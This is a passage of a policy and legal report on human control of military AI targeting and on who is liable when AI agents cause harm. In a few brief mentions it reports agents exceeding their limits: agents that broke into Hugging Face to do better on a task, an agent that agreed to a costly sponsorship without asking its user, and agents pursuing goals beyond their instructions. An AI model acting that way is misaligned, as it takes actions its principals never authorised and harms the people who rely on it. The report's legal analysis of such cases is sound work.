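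According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and take manual control if something failed. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. After the bus attack, investigators could use this record to find out what the drone had mistaken for a tank. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If one drone aimed at a bus and a supervisor stopped it, every other commander using the same software could learn of the fault before anyone died. That would partly answer the objection that Miller's approach needs a first attack to serve as a warning.

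The bill would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. It would assign the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. With that cut, the office would probably have to test fewer weapons or test them less thoroughly.

The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not describe what that judgment would look like, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out. Even so, an inspector can check whether a drone has a working stop control and has stored its targeting data, which is easier than deciding whether someone's judgment was appropriate.

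The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind. It also addresses a gap in the directive. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it calls for guidelines on AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force.

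Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's. Neither had become law by early December. Both chambers must pass the same text, and negotiators could drop the Senate's rules.

### Flexible and fixed standards

Other governments use different words for the human role. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, compares the main terms in a 2026 article on AI and targeting.

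| Who uses or supports it | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Military policy since 2012, reissued in 2023 |
| United Kingdom | "Appropriate human oversight", alongside "meaningful human control" through involvement that suits the context | Military policy; the first phrase is in a 2024 publication |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Principles agreed in 2021 and revised in 2024 |
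| 42 states in a joint statement of September 2025 | "Meaningful human control" | A proposal in international talks |

The Cove describes the American, British and NATO wordings as closely related because all three rest on the same laws of war, which require a commander to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. The wordings differ mainly in the procedures, training and records they imply. Australia has not chosen between them in its published doctrine. In practice, Australian officers often work to whatever standard an ally has built into its targeting software.

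A ship under attack illustrates the case for flexible rules. Suppose 20 armed drones fly towards a destroyer, and the crew has 40 seconds to shoot them down. A sailor who had to approve each shot would have two seconds per drone, and would end up approving every shot without time to judge it. This would endanger the crew without protecting any civilians, as long as someone had already checked the area for airliners and fishing boats. The important human decision is when to turn on the gun's automatic mode. A gun that fired by itself in a crowded city would need much closer control, so a single rule for both would be too strict for the ship or too lax for the city.

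*Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, sets out three arguments that American diplomats repeat: existing law already demands human judgment where it matters, fixed rules would handicap armies whose enemies ignore them, and people remain accountable throughout. The first is fair, but the law does not specify how long a commander must spend on a decision. The second could be used against almost any law of war. The third is weaker than it sounds because it is hard to convict a commander for a machine's mistake.

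Supporters of a fixed standard worry that an army short of time will accept less review as "appropriate". The people who decide how much review is enough are often the ones who want the strike to go ahead. A colonel cannot tell beforehand whether 20 seconds of review will count as appropriate, and an investigator would struggle to prove afterwards that it was too short. A fixed minimum would also help a junior officer resist pressure, because she could cite the rule instead of defending her own caution. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons.

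"Meaningful human control" is not a fixed standard by itself, however. It does not specify how long a review must last or how large an area a weapon may search, so two states could support it and still disagree about the colonel's drone. On Miller's interpretation, she could have meaningful control without approving each shot if she kept the drone to a quiet stretch of road for a few hours. That is close to what the American directive already requires of her. A rule becomes fixed when it includes a requirement that someone can check, such as a limit on area or a record of each target.

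It seems best to combine specific rules with a general standard, as traffic law does with speed limits and a duty to drive carefully. An army could require a person to select every target in a populated area, set a maximum time and distance for autonomous weapons elsewhere, and still expect commanders to do more when necessary. *Human Responsibility Retained* similarly finds real advantages in the American approach but recommends minimum review procedures and stricter control of high-risk functions.

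### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017 in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the group adopted eleven principles, including that people cannot delegate their responsibility under the laws of war to machines. States have found it much harder to turn those principles into rules. In March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard based on "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", as the Lieber Institute reports.

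A requirement of good faith would be easy to meet, since an officer who trusts a faulty system and approves its target in five seconds may be acting in good faith. Most of the constraint would have to come from the requirement of care, and states would still need to agree on how much care an officer owes.

At a review conference in November 2026, the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not commit to negotiating a treaty. The instrument could be a treaty or a declaration with no legal force. The decision still goes further than the experts' previous task, which was to formulate elements that an instrument might contain.

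Consensus means that any member can block the result, including those that most want to use autonomous weapons. But any text adopted would have the support of major military powers. States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. For now, commanders have no new international rule to follow and must rely on existing law and their own country's policy.

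### Lavender and nominal approval

Israel's use of its Lavender system in Gaza raises the question of whether a rule requiring human approval would be enough. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, that officers reviewed each target for about 20 seconds, and that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

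The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources that helps analysts but does not replace them. It called the reported figures "baseless in fact" and said they reflected a misunderstanding of its orders and of international law.

If Abraham's account is right, a person was in the loop for the targets that Lavender suggested, and this still failed, partly because of what the officers checked. They reportedly checked mainly that the target was male. This could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a male police officer or a man who shared a fighter's name. Spending ten minutes on this check would not have helped. A useful review would have needed evidence that did not come from Lavender, such as a recent intelligence report on the man.

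A proper review would have been a lot of work, but feasible. One officer spending 20 seconds on each of the reported 37,000 names could finish in about 206 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 6,200 hours, or about eight weeks for 20 officers working eight hours a day. Someone would also have to check for civilians nearby just before each strike. If an army at war decides that this is too slow, it should strike fewer people, because commanders choose the pace of approvals and can answer for that choice.

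The Cove argues that the disagreement over the numbers does not affect the main lesson. Either Israel's procedures were inadequate, or they were adequate but too poorly documented to withstand an independent review. Israel may instead have good records and keep them secret, but then nobody outside the military can confirm its denial. Records of which separate sources each officer consulted, and how often officers rejected a name, would do more to settle the matter than another statement from either side.

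Lavender also reveals a gap in Directive 3000.09. It produced names and did not fire anything, so an American version would probably not count as a weapon system, and the directive would not apply to it. The directive does apply to a gun that defends a ship by itself, even though the gun is much less likely to kill a civilian in his home. The House's proposed guidelines would cover software like Lavender.

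*Human Responsibility Retained* suggests that flexible judgment may work in short engagements, when operators can concentrate, but can become a formality in a long campaign with thousands of targets. This fits the evidence on automation bias. It also counts against a fixed rule that requires only a person's approval, since people can approve targets as quickly as their commanders demand.

### Ninety seconds to approve a strike

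The article on The Cove describes an Australian commander who has to make such a decision at 02:47. A model supplied by an ally has recommended a strike on one of seven targets that a joint operations centre has been following since the previous shift. The ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The model gives a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise.

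The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?", checks one point with the ally's intelligence staff and authorises the strike. The strike goes as planned and the estimate of civilian harm proves correct, but the commander thinks about it for the next six months because they had to invent the procedure on the spot. Australia's military AI policy of March 2026 requires lawful use, respect for stated values and proportionate controls, but it does not specify what a commander should do in these 90 seconds.

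The article proposes five procedures for units to try. It leaves the wording and forms to each unit, but in this case the procedures might work as follows.

| Procedure | What people would do at 02:47 | Record it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Call-and-response | The operator reads out the recommendation, the score, the model's identifier and any warning about its data, and the commander acknowledges each one | A checklist, signed by the commander, of what he or she had heard |
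| Bias flag | Someone marks the recommendation as suspect because an ally supplied the model | The type of warning and the name of the person who raised it |
| Second pair of eyes | A second officer must agree, because an ally supplied the recommendation | The second officer's authorisation, with his or her rank and role |
| Legal officer's script | The legal officer asks five set questions, and the commander acknowledges them | A form that includes the questions and answers |
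| After-action review | The unit examines the strike afterwards | A report on the model, its score, the checks people made and any warning, which goes to the larger formation |

The legal officer's first question is whether the unit can identify the target as lawful from evidence other than the AI's recommendation. This is the most useful question, and the officers using Lavender reportedly did not ask it. The next three concern the likely harm to civilians, the source of the data, and whether Australia's own rules of engagement allow the strike, whatever the ally's standard may be. The last is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. It requires more than a tick, so the answer may reveal a doubt the other questions missed. But an officer who expects an investigator to read the answer might prefer to say "nothing".

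All this would barely fit into 90 seconds. The legal officer would have 30 seconds, or six for each question. If the call-and-response and the second officer took 20 seconds each, the commander would have 20 left to think. Most of the work therefore has to happen earlier. The centre had been following the seven targets for hours, so the legal officer could have examined the evidence on each before any became urgent. The final 90 seconds would then be for checking whether anything had changed, such as a family having just arrived at the house.

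The score of 0.94 needs the same early attention. If the model is well calibrated, about six in 100 recommendations with that score are wrong. If all seven targets had the same score and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 35%. If nobody has compared the model's scores with what investigators later found, the number may mean very little. The score also does not measure whether a strike would do too much harm to civilians. A record that a commander heard and acknowledged the score does not show that the commander understood it.

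The after-action review could correct this over time. If each unit records the score and later finds out whether the target was genuine, the formation can work out how often a target scored 0.94 is misidentified. Units have to review even the strikes that seem successful, since killing a wrongly identified man may look like a success until someone asks who he was. They should also record the recommendations that commanders rejected. The ally would have to report updates to its model, because results from one version may not apply to the next. The article similarly suggests that Australia should repeat its legal review of targeting software when the underlying model changes.

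The bias flag is the weakest of the five because it only adds paperwork and a later review, without stopping the strike. In a coalition that depends on one ally's software, almost every recommendation would have a flag, and people would soon ignore the flags. The flags would work better if units had to find a second source before striking on a flagged recommendation, except when troops were under attack.

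None of the five procedures covers what happens if the 90 seconds run out before everyone has answered. The article reminds officers that they can say no, but a tired commander with an ally waiting on the radio may find that hard. A unit could make refusal the default for any strike that is not protecting people from immediate attack. The commander would then have to justify firing, but not letting the time run out.

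## When the deployer is liable for what its agent does

Most people harmed by an AI agent want compensation more than punishment, and compensation is a matter for civil law. In most countries an AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot own money, owe a duty or be a party to a case. As Solicitors Journal explains, the claimant therefore has to attribute the agent's actions to a person or company. The deployer is usually the easiest to find, because the claimant has often dealt with it already.

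### Attributing an agent's actions to a company

In California, a deployer sued over harm allegedly caused by its AI agent may not argue in its defence that the agent "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars this defence for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI.

Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the law does not create strict liability. Defendants keep their other defences, and may still bring evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether somebody else was partly at fault. A company can no longer argue that the agent decided by itself, but it can often make the same argument by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do.

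*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, gives a more general account of attribution. Gervais and Nay call AI agents phantoms because their actions affect people's legal rights but they cannot bear responsibility. They reject the common argument that, because software has no intentions, every act must lead back to a person who intended it. In two experiments, they tested whether agents keep pursuing a goal after repeated failures and whether they invent negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. They argue that the results show a gap between what people tell an agent and what it does. They also reject the common proposal to make the agent a legal person, which they think is unnecessary.

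Gervais and Nay argue that intent in law has never depended solely on what went on in someone's mind. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man said he had signed away his farm as a joke, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require intent, although a company has no mind. Gervais and Nay conclude that a court can treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose and attribute it to the people or companies behind the agent.

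They suggest five factors for deciding when to do so: how far the agent went beyond its instructions, whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting was. No court has adopted these as a test. The fourth factor is an odd fit, because an action is no more deliberate when nobody can explain it, though that may be a good reason to make the claimant's task easier. The factors also do not by themselves settle whether the deployer, the developer or the user should pay.

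A claimant who finds a legal person to sue may still not be paid. Gervais and Nay note that in several US states, an AI system can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. A claimant could win a lawsuit against that company and collect nothing because its bank account is empty.

### Contracts and statements

To win a contract case, a claimant must prove that there was a contract, that the company broke it, and how much the claimant lost as a result. The claimant does not usually have to prove carelessness, so the supplier can claim its €40,000 from the manufacturer regardless of how the agent came to pay a fraudster.

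Claims are harder when the agent itself made the promise, because the claimant has to show that it bound the company. American statutes on electronic transactions accept contracts made by "electronic agents" without anyone reviewing them. According to Gervais and Nay, the company's decision to use the system for transactions supplies the necessary intent. The law firm FKKS expects American courts to apply three ideas from the law on human agents:

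- **Actual authority:** the company allowed the agent to act, through instructions, settings or a habit of letting it do such things.
- **Apparent authority:** the company's conduct gave an outsider good reason to think the agent was allowed to act.
- **Ratification:** the company found out about an unauthorised deal and knowingly kept the benefit.

Suppose the retailer limits its sales agent to discounts of 10%, and the agent offers a customer 20%. The agent had no actual authority to offer that much, but the customer could not see the limit and had no reason to doubt the offer, so the retailer is probably bound. But a customer who talks the agent into selling a €2,000 sofa for €1 can hardly say he believed the retailer had agreed. An unpredictable agent will also produce cases in between, such as a 60% discount, which could be a mistake or a clearance sale.

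A court may also need to know what a party was thinking when only software was involved. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore led programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and B2C2, the trader that had gained from them, sued. The exchange argued that the contracts were invalid because of a mistake. In 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's when he wrote the trading program, and B2C2 won its contract claim. That test works for software that follows fixed rules, but it is difficult to apply to an agent built on a language model, because nobody wrote a rule for the trade. A court might instead look at what the deployer knew when it set the agent's limits, or when it noticed the trade and did nothing.

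The best-known case about a company's automated statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said Moffatt could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy, explained on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow claims after travel.

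Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, made a false statement without reasonable care, and caused a loss because the claimant reasonably relied on the statement. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

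Other courts may treat the ruling as persuasive, but it doesn't bind them, even in British Columbia. It also concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that took an action. The claim depended on carelessness, and Air Canada gave the tribunal little evidence of the care it had taken. An airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence.

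Regulators have since taken a similar view under laws against misleading customers. New Zealand's Commerce Commission issued guidance on 18 November 2026. According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), a business can be liable when its chatbot promises a nonexistent refund policy, even if the business bought the chatbot from another company.

### Negligence and the missing approval step

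People who have no contract with the deployer and have not relied on anything it said usually have to prove negligence. They must show that the deployer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss of a foreseeable kind. Courts readily recognise a duty not to injure people or damage their property. They are much more reluctant to recognise one when a stranger has only lost money, so negligence does not cover many of the financial mistakes an agent might make.

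Suppose a property company lets an agent control the heating in an empty office building and tells it to save energy. On a freezing night, the agent turns the heating off, which it can do without anyone's approval. A pipe bursts, and the water ruins €60,000 of stock in the shop next door. Was the company negligent?

American courts sometimes answer such questions with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. The barge's attendant had gone ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is owed if

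*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the loss if it happens. Courts seldom put real numbers into the formula, and judges elsewhere weigh the same things less formally.

Suppose that turning off the heating on a freezing night causes a flood one time in 1,000. *P* × *L* is then €60,000 ÷ 1,000, or €60. Having a caretaker approve the decision costs €15, so the company would seem negligent for not requiring it if the caretaker always refused. But as with the retailer's approval threshold, only the loss that a precaution actually prevents should count. The table applies this to the caretaker and to a thermostat that stops the temperature falling below 5°C. The thermostat costs €200, or €10 a night if there are 20 freezing nights in its first winter.

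| Precaution | Cost per freezing night | Floods prevented | Average loss prevented | Worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a caretaker who knows the building | €15 | 70% | €42 | Yes |
| Approval by someone answering hundreds of requests | €15 | One in seven | About €9 | No |
| Thermostat with a fixed minimum | €10 | Nearly all | About €60 | Yes |

The same percentages also affect proof of causation. The shopkeeper must normally show that the missing precaution would, more likely than not, have prevented the flood. She can show this if a typical reviewer would have caught the mistake 70% of the time. But if the rate is one in seven, as it was when professional testers reviewed dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, the company can reply that a reviewer would probably have approved the decision. Evidence that people are bad at checking AI can therefore help a company that had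 nobody checking. The shopkeeper would have a stronger claim if she based it on the missing thermostat.

The agent's unpredictability causes the claimant most trouble with *P*, because she must show how likely the flood seemed beforehand. A court that already knows about the flood may overestimate that likelihood. The company's logs from earlier winters might help, but not if the developer replaced the model a week before the flood. Unpredictability is less of an obstacle to proving foreseeability, because in many courts she only has to show that the kind of harm was foreseeable. Pipes are well known to burst in unheated buildings, so it hardly matters that nobody could have predicted the agent's reasoning. Her case would be harder if the agent had caused a kind of damage no one had seen before.

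### Judging a reviewer's capacity

Suppose the company did have a reviewer, and she approved the shut-off in two seconds. The company could point to her as proof of its care. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a 2026 proposal published by the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that courts should ask whether a reviewer had the capacity to catch the mistake, not just whether one was present. Under this standard, a deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities, particularly where the stakes are high.

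Htin suggests that a court could look at whether the system makes reviewers reach their own view before they see the AI's, and whether it shows when the AI is dealing with a situation unlike those in its training data. The court could also look at whether reviewers practise handling failures. Htin's example is Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021 after its automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes.

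For the heating agent, this would mean asking whether the reviewer could see the weather forecast, knew about the pipes and had time to think. The standard would also make it harder for a company to blame a reviewer who had no realistic chance of succeeding.

Htin goes too far, however, in suggesting that a deployer might not be negligent at all when its AI finds patterns that people cannot see, such as faint signs of a tumour. Htin says that the burden of checking such output is effectively infinite, but that would rule out negligence only if a human check were the sole possible precaution. A hospital could order a second kind of scan, limit the AI to certain patients or decide not to use it, and a court can ask whether any of those precautions would have been worth the burden. Htin also writes that if a deployer skips these design steps to save money and serious harm follows, the breach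 will be mathematically evident. But a court would still need some estimate of *P*, and the claimant would still have to show that a better-designed review would have prevented the harm.

### Treating the agent like an employee

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for a wrong committed by someone acting on its behalf. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the driver's employer has to pay, however carefully it chose and trained the driver. The cyclist must prove that the driver committed a wrong, that the driver was an employee or in a similar position, and that the wrong was closely connected with the job. This route would appeal to people harmed by AI agents because they would not need to identify a precaution the deployer should have taken.

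Vicarious liability runs into much the same obstacles as command responsibility. An AI agent isn't a person, so nobody can employ it, and it owes nobody a duty of care, so it cannot be negligent. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics, published a non-binding statement on English law. According to Solicitors Journal, the taskforce concluded that the doctrine is difficult to apply directly to AI systems, but that an employer may be liable when a human employee causes harm by using AI at work.

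If a technician at the property company removed the agent's temperature limit to avoid paperwork, the company would probably be liable for his carelessness, even if its managers knew nothing about it. The gap in liability is limited to cases where every employee took reasonable care and the agent still caused harm.

Courts or legislators could decide whether a deployer is liable by asking whether a human employee who did the same thing as the agent would have been at fault. This test works fairly well if the agent does a job that people also do. A caretaker who turned off the heating in a frost would be careless, so a company would be liable if its agent did the same. The comparison fails when an agent makes a mistake that no person would make, or when it makes decisions faster than a person could, such as 10,000 an hour.

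Courts would also have to decide which actions are part of the agent's job. An employer normally has to pay when an employee does the job badly, but not when the employee is pursuing private business. An AI agent has no private business, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face broke rules mainly to do better on a task OpenAI had set them. If almost everything an agent does counts as work, the analogy with employment would make deployers liable for more than employers are.

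Some writers doubt that the comparison with a human agent is the right place to start. *Machines Without Principals* asks whether a fully autonomous machine can fairly count as anybody's agent, or whether the law needs a different basis for liability. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would look at how the person and the agent interacted in each case. The user may have used the agent purely as a tool or planned the action with it, or the agent may have drifted from what the user wanted. Yao draws on the law about people who act together, and leaves pure tool use to the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings. The property company's case looks most like drift if the company only asked the agent to save energy. But if an employee discussed the frost with the agent and they settled on a plan, the company could hardly claim that the result was unexpected.

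### Mobley v. Workday

In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court used the word "agent" in its older legal sense, meaning a party that acts on another's behalf. Workday sells software that many employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and did not get any of them.

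Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 the federal court in California allowed the main discrimination claims to proceed, on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated some of the rejection of candidates to it. The "agent" in this theory is the company, which can pay damages, not its software. Under this theory, Workday can be sued as well as the employers, who are still responsible for their own hiring.

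Many of these claims do not require proof that anyone intended to discriminate. A claimant can instead show that a hiring practice excludes one group much more often than another. This avoids the question of what an AI intended, but the claimant needs data on thousands of applications, and the companies hold most of that data.

In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminates. In 2026 FKKS still described the court as having allowed the case to proceed, and thought the case significant mainly because it suggests that an AI supplier can be directly liable alongside the company that uses the AI.

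### Breach of regulatory duties

A regulator can act without waiting for someone to sue. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance for businesses that use agents to answer customers, process refunds or run advertising. Under this guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what its agent does, as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance is not legally binding (RPC, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026), but the consumer law behind it is.

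On 30 October 2026 the CMA and the UK regulators for financial services, data protection and communications issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which shop or organise tasks for consumers. According to DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement explains how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents, what work the four regulators have under way and how they will cooperate. It therefore clarifies the regulators' position but creates no new right to compensation. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, DRCF (2026) also set out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

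When Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) said that the usual consumer rules apply to it, including those on fair terms and misleading information. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), from the financial regulator, addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

An individual who wants compensation for a breach of regulatory duty must usually prove that the law lets individuals sue, that the company broke it, and that the breach caused the loss. Many claims fail on the first point. The EU AI Act, for example, lets people complain to a regulator but does not itself entitle them to damages. Under data protection law, by contrast, if an agent unlawfully discloses someone's medical records, that person can claim compensation for the resulting harm, and the company avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any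 way responsible for the disclosure.

How much an agent's unpredictability matters depends on what the law requires. A ban on misleading customers concerns the result, so a company gains little by saying it did not expect the agent's answer. A duty to take reasonable precautions raises the same difficulties as negligence. Laws that require intent are the hardest to apply. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and perhaps nobody intended what the agent did.

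Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, sees less of a problem. In September 2026 he compared agents to tools, and said that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This is a good answer to a company that tries to avoid blame by saying its agent followed instructions, but it does not help when an agent does something nobody asked for.

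*Amazon v. Perplexity* was an easier case because the agent did what its maker intended. Perplexity's shopping agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 a federal court in California temporarily barred this, finding that Amazon would probably win under the hacking laws because the customers had given permission but Amazon had not. FKKS reports that the case then went to an appeals court. If the ruling stands, users cannot assume that their consent is enough when they send an agent to another company's website.

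### Whether deployers should be strictly liable

Under strict liability, the shopkeeper would only have to prove that the company's agent caused the flood. She would not need to estimate *P*, find a missing precaution or reconstruct the agent's reasoning. English law has had a rule of this kind since the 1860s. Under *Rylands v Fletcher*, people can be liable without fault if they bring something dangerous onto their land for an unusual purpose and it escapes. Singapore's IMDA considered the same approach for AI agents in a May 2026 discussion paper but reached no firm conclusion, according to Solicitors Journal.

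Strict liability would also affect whether companies use an agent at all. Suppose that each year the heating agent saves the company €500 but, even with every worthwhile precaution, does an average of €700 of damage to the neighbours. Under a negligence rule, the company pays nothing because it has been careful, so it keeps the agent and the neighbours bear the loss. Under strict liability, the company pays the €700 and has good reason to stop using the agent.

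Under strict liability, a careful company will have fewer accidents to pay for than a careless one, though critics are right that the rule treats the two alike once an accident has happened. Htin worries that strict liability is a poor fit for systems that change after release, because negligence can impose a continuing duty to monitor them. But strict liability is compatible with continued monitoring, since a company that has to pay for every accident has a strong reason to do it.

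The better reply concerns small deployers. Suppose a woman who owns one small building rents the same heating agent for €30 a month. She can't inspect the model, and the developer may replace it overnight. FKKS expects suppliers to disclaim liability, cap damages and pass legal duties on to the deployer in their contracts, and she is in no position to negotiate. Small firms already struggle with existing rules. In discussions run by DRCF, companies said that smaller organisations and sole traders particularly needed clearer guidance on privacy law. A €60,000 bill might bankrupt her, and then the shopkeeper would not be paid either.

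Htin uses the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For a fault in the model, this is usually the developer, who can fix it once for all its customers. Making small deployers strictly liable could leave the developer with too little reason to fix such faults. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds that the gaps in liability for AI agents are especially serious for developers.

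But the owner still decides what the agent can control. Without understanding the model, she can install a thermostat with a minimum temperature, or let the agent recommend settings but not change them. Some commentators compare AI agents to animals, because keepers of wild animals are often strictly liable while keepers of pets are liable only if they were careless or knew the animal was dangerous. The comparison is useful, but an agent's danger depends on its permissions as well as its model.

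A sensible rule would therefore make deployers strictly liable for injury and property damage when they give an agent direct control over something dangerous, and leave other cases to negligence law. This would be hard on the small owner if the model was at fault, which is a good reason to let the owner recover the money from the developer. It is a weak reason to leave the shopkeeper with the loss, because she couldn't inspect the model either and had no say in whether to use it.

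## When the developer is liable, and who pays

The owner of a small building can recover what she paid her neighbour from the developer only if the law or her contract makes the developer liable too. These liability rules developed around ordinary goods. A company cannot change a toaster after selling it, so courts mostly ask whether it was safe on the day of sale. The developer of an AI agent often runs the model on its own servers and can quickly change it for every customer. The developer therefore has far more power to prevent later accidents, and some laws now hold it responsible for longer.

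### Defects, warnings and updates

Under product liability, a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defective product. The claimant has to prove the defect, but not that the manufacturer was careless. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. An AI agent that controls heating has a manufacturing defect if one customer receives a corrupted copy, a design defect if every copy can turn off the heating in a frost, and a warning defect if the developer doesn't warn customers about a risk they cannot see. In many states a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have been safer, so a design claim still involves much of the argument about whether the developer was careful.

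American courts are still working out when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

A general warning that AI makes mistakes may not protect a developer. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The case was about published statements, but the same defence would be weaker for an agent, which may have acted before anyone could check.

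Yao suggests that a careful developer should build an agent that checks that an action stays within the user's limits, makes clear how reliable its information is, confirms important steps with the user and keeps a log. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. A developer that followed Yao's standard would have made the agent ask him before agreeing to the sponsorship.

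### Software under the revised EU directive

The EU has rewritten its product liability law with this continuing control in mind. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive does not count information as a product, so it is unclear whether it covers a chatbot's bad advice. It more clearly covers damage caused by an agent that shuts down a boiler, because the damage comes from running the software.

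A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the product's ability to learn after release. According to the directive's introductory notes, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Unpredictability can help a defendant in a negligence case, but it does not excuse the developer under the directive. The developer also cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect in the manual.

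A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. The ability to supply updates counts as control, so the developer of a hosted agent will rarely lack control. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a developer that does not fix a dangerous weakness may have to pay for the resulting harm. If the injured person carelessly failed to install a fix, a court can reduce the compensation.

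Developers can still avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge available at any time while they controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. If researchers publish a new way to deceive heating agents in March, a developer might have this defence for a flood in February but not for one in June. Countries may remove the defence for particular types of product.

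An agent often has two developers, because one company trains the model and another builds the agent around it. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, both are liable, and the claimant can demand full compensation from either. The model's developer is not liable if it proves that the agent's design, or instructions from the agent's developer, caused the defect.

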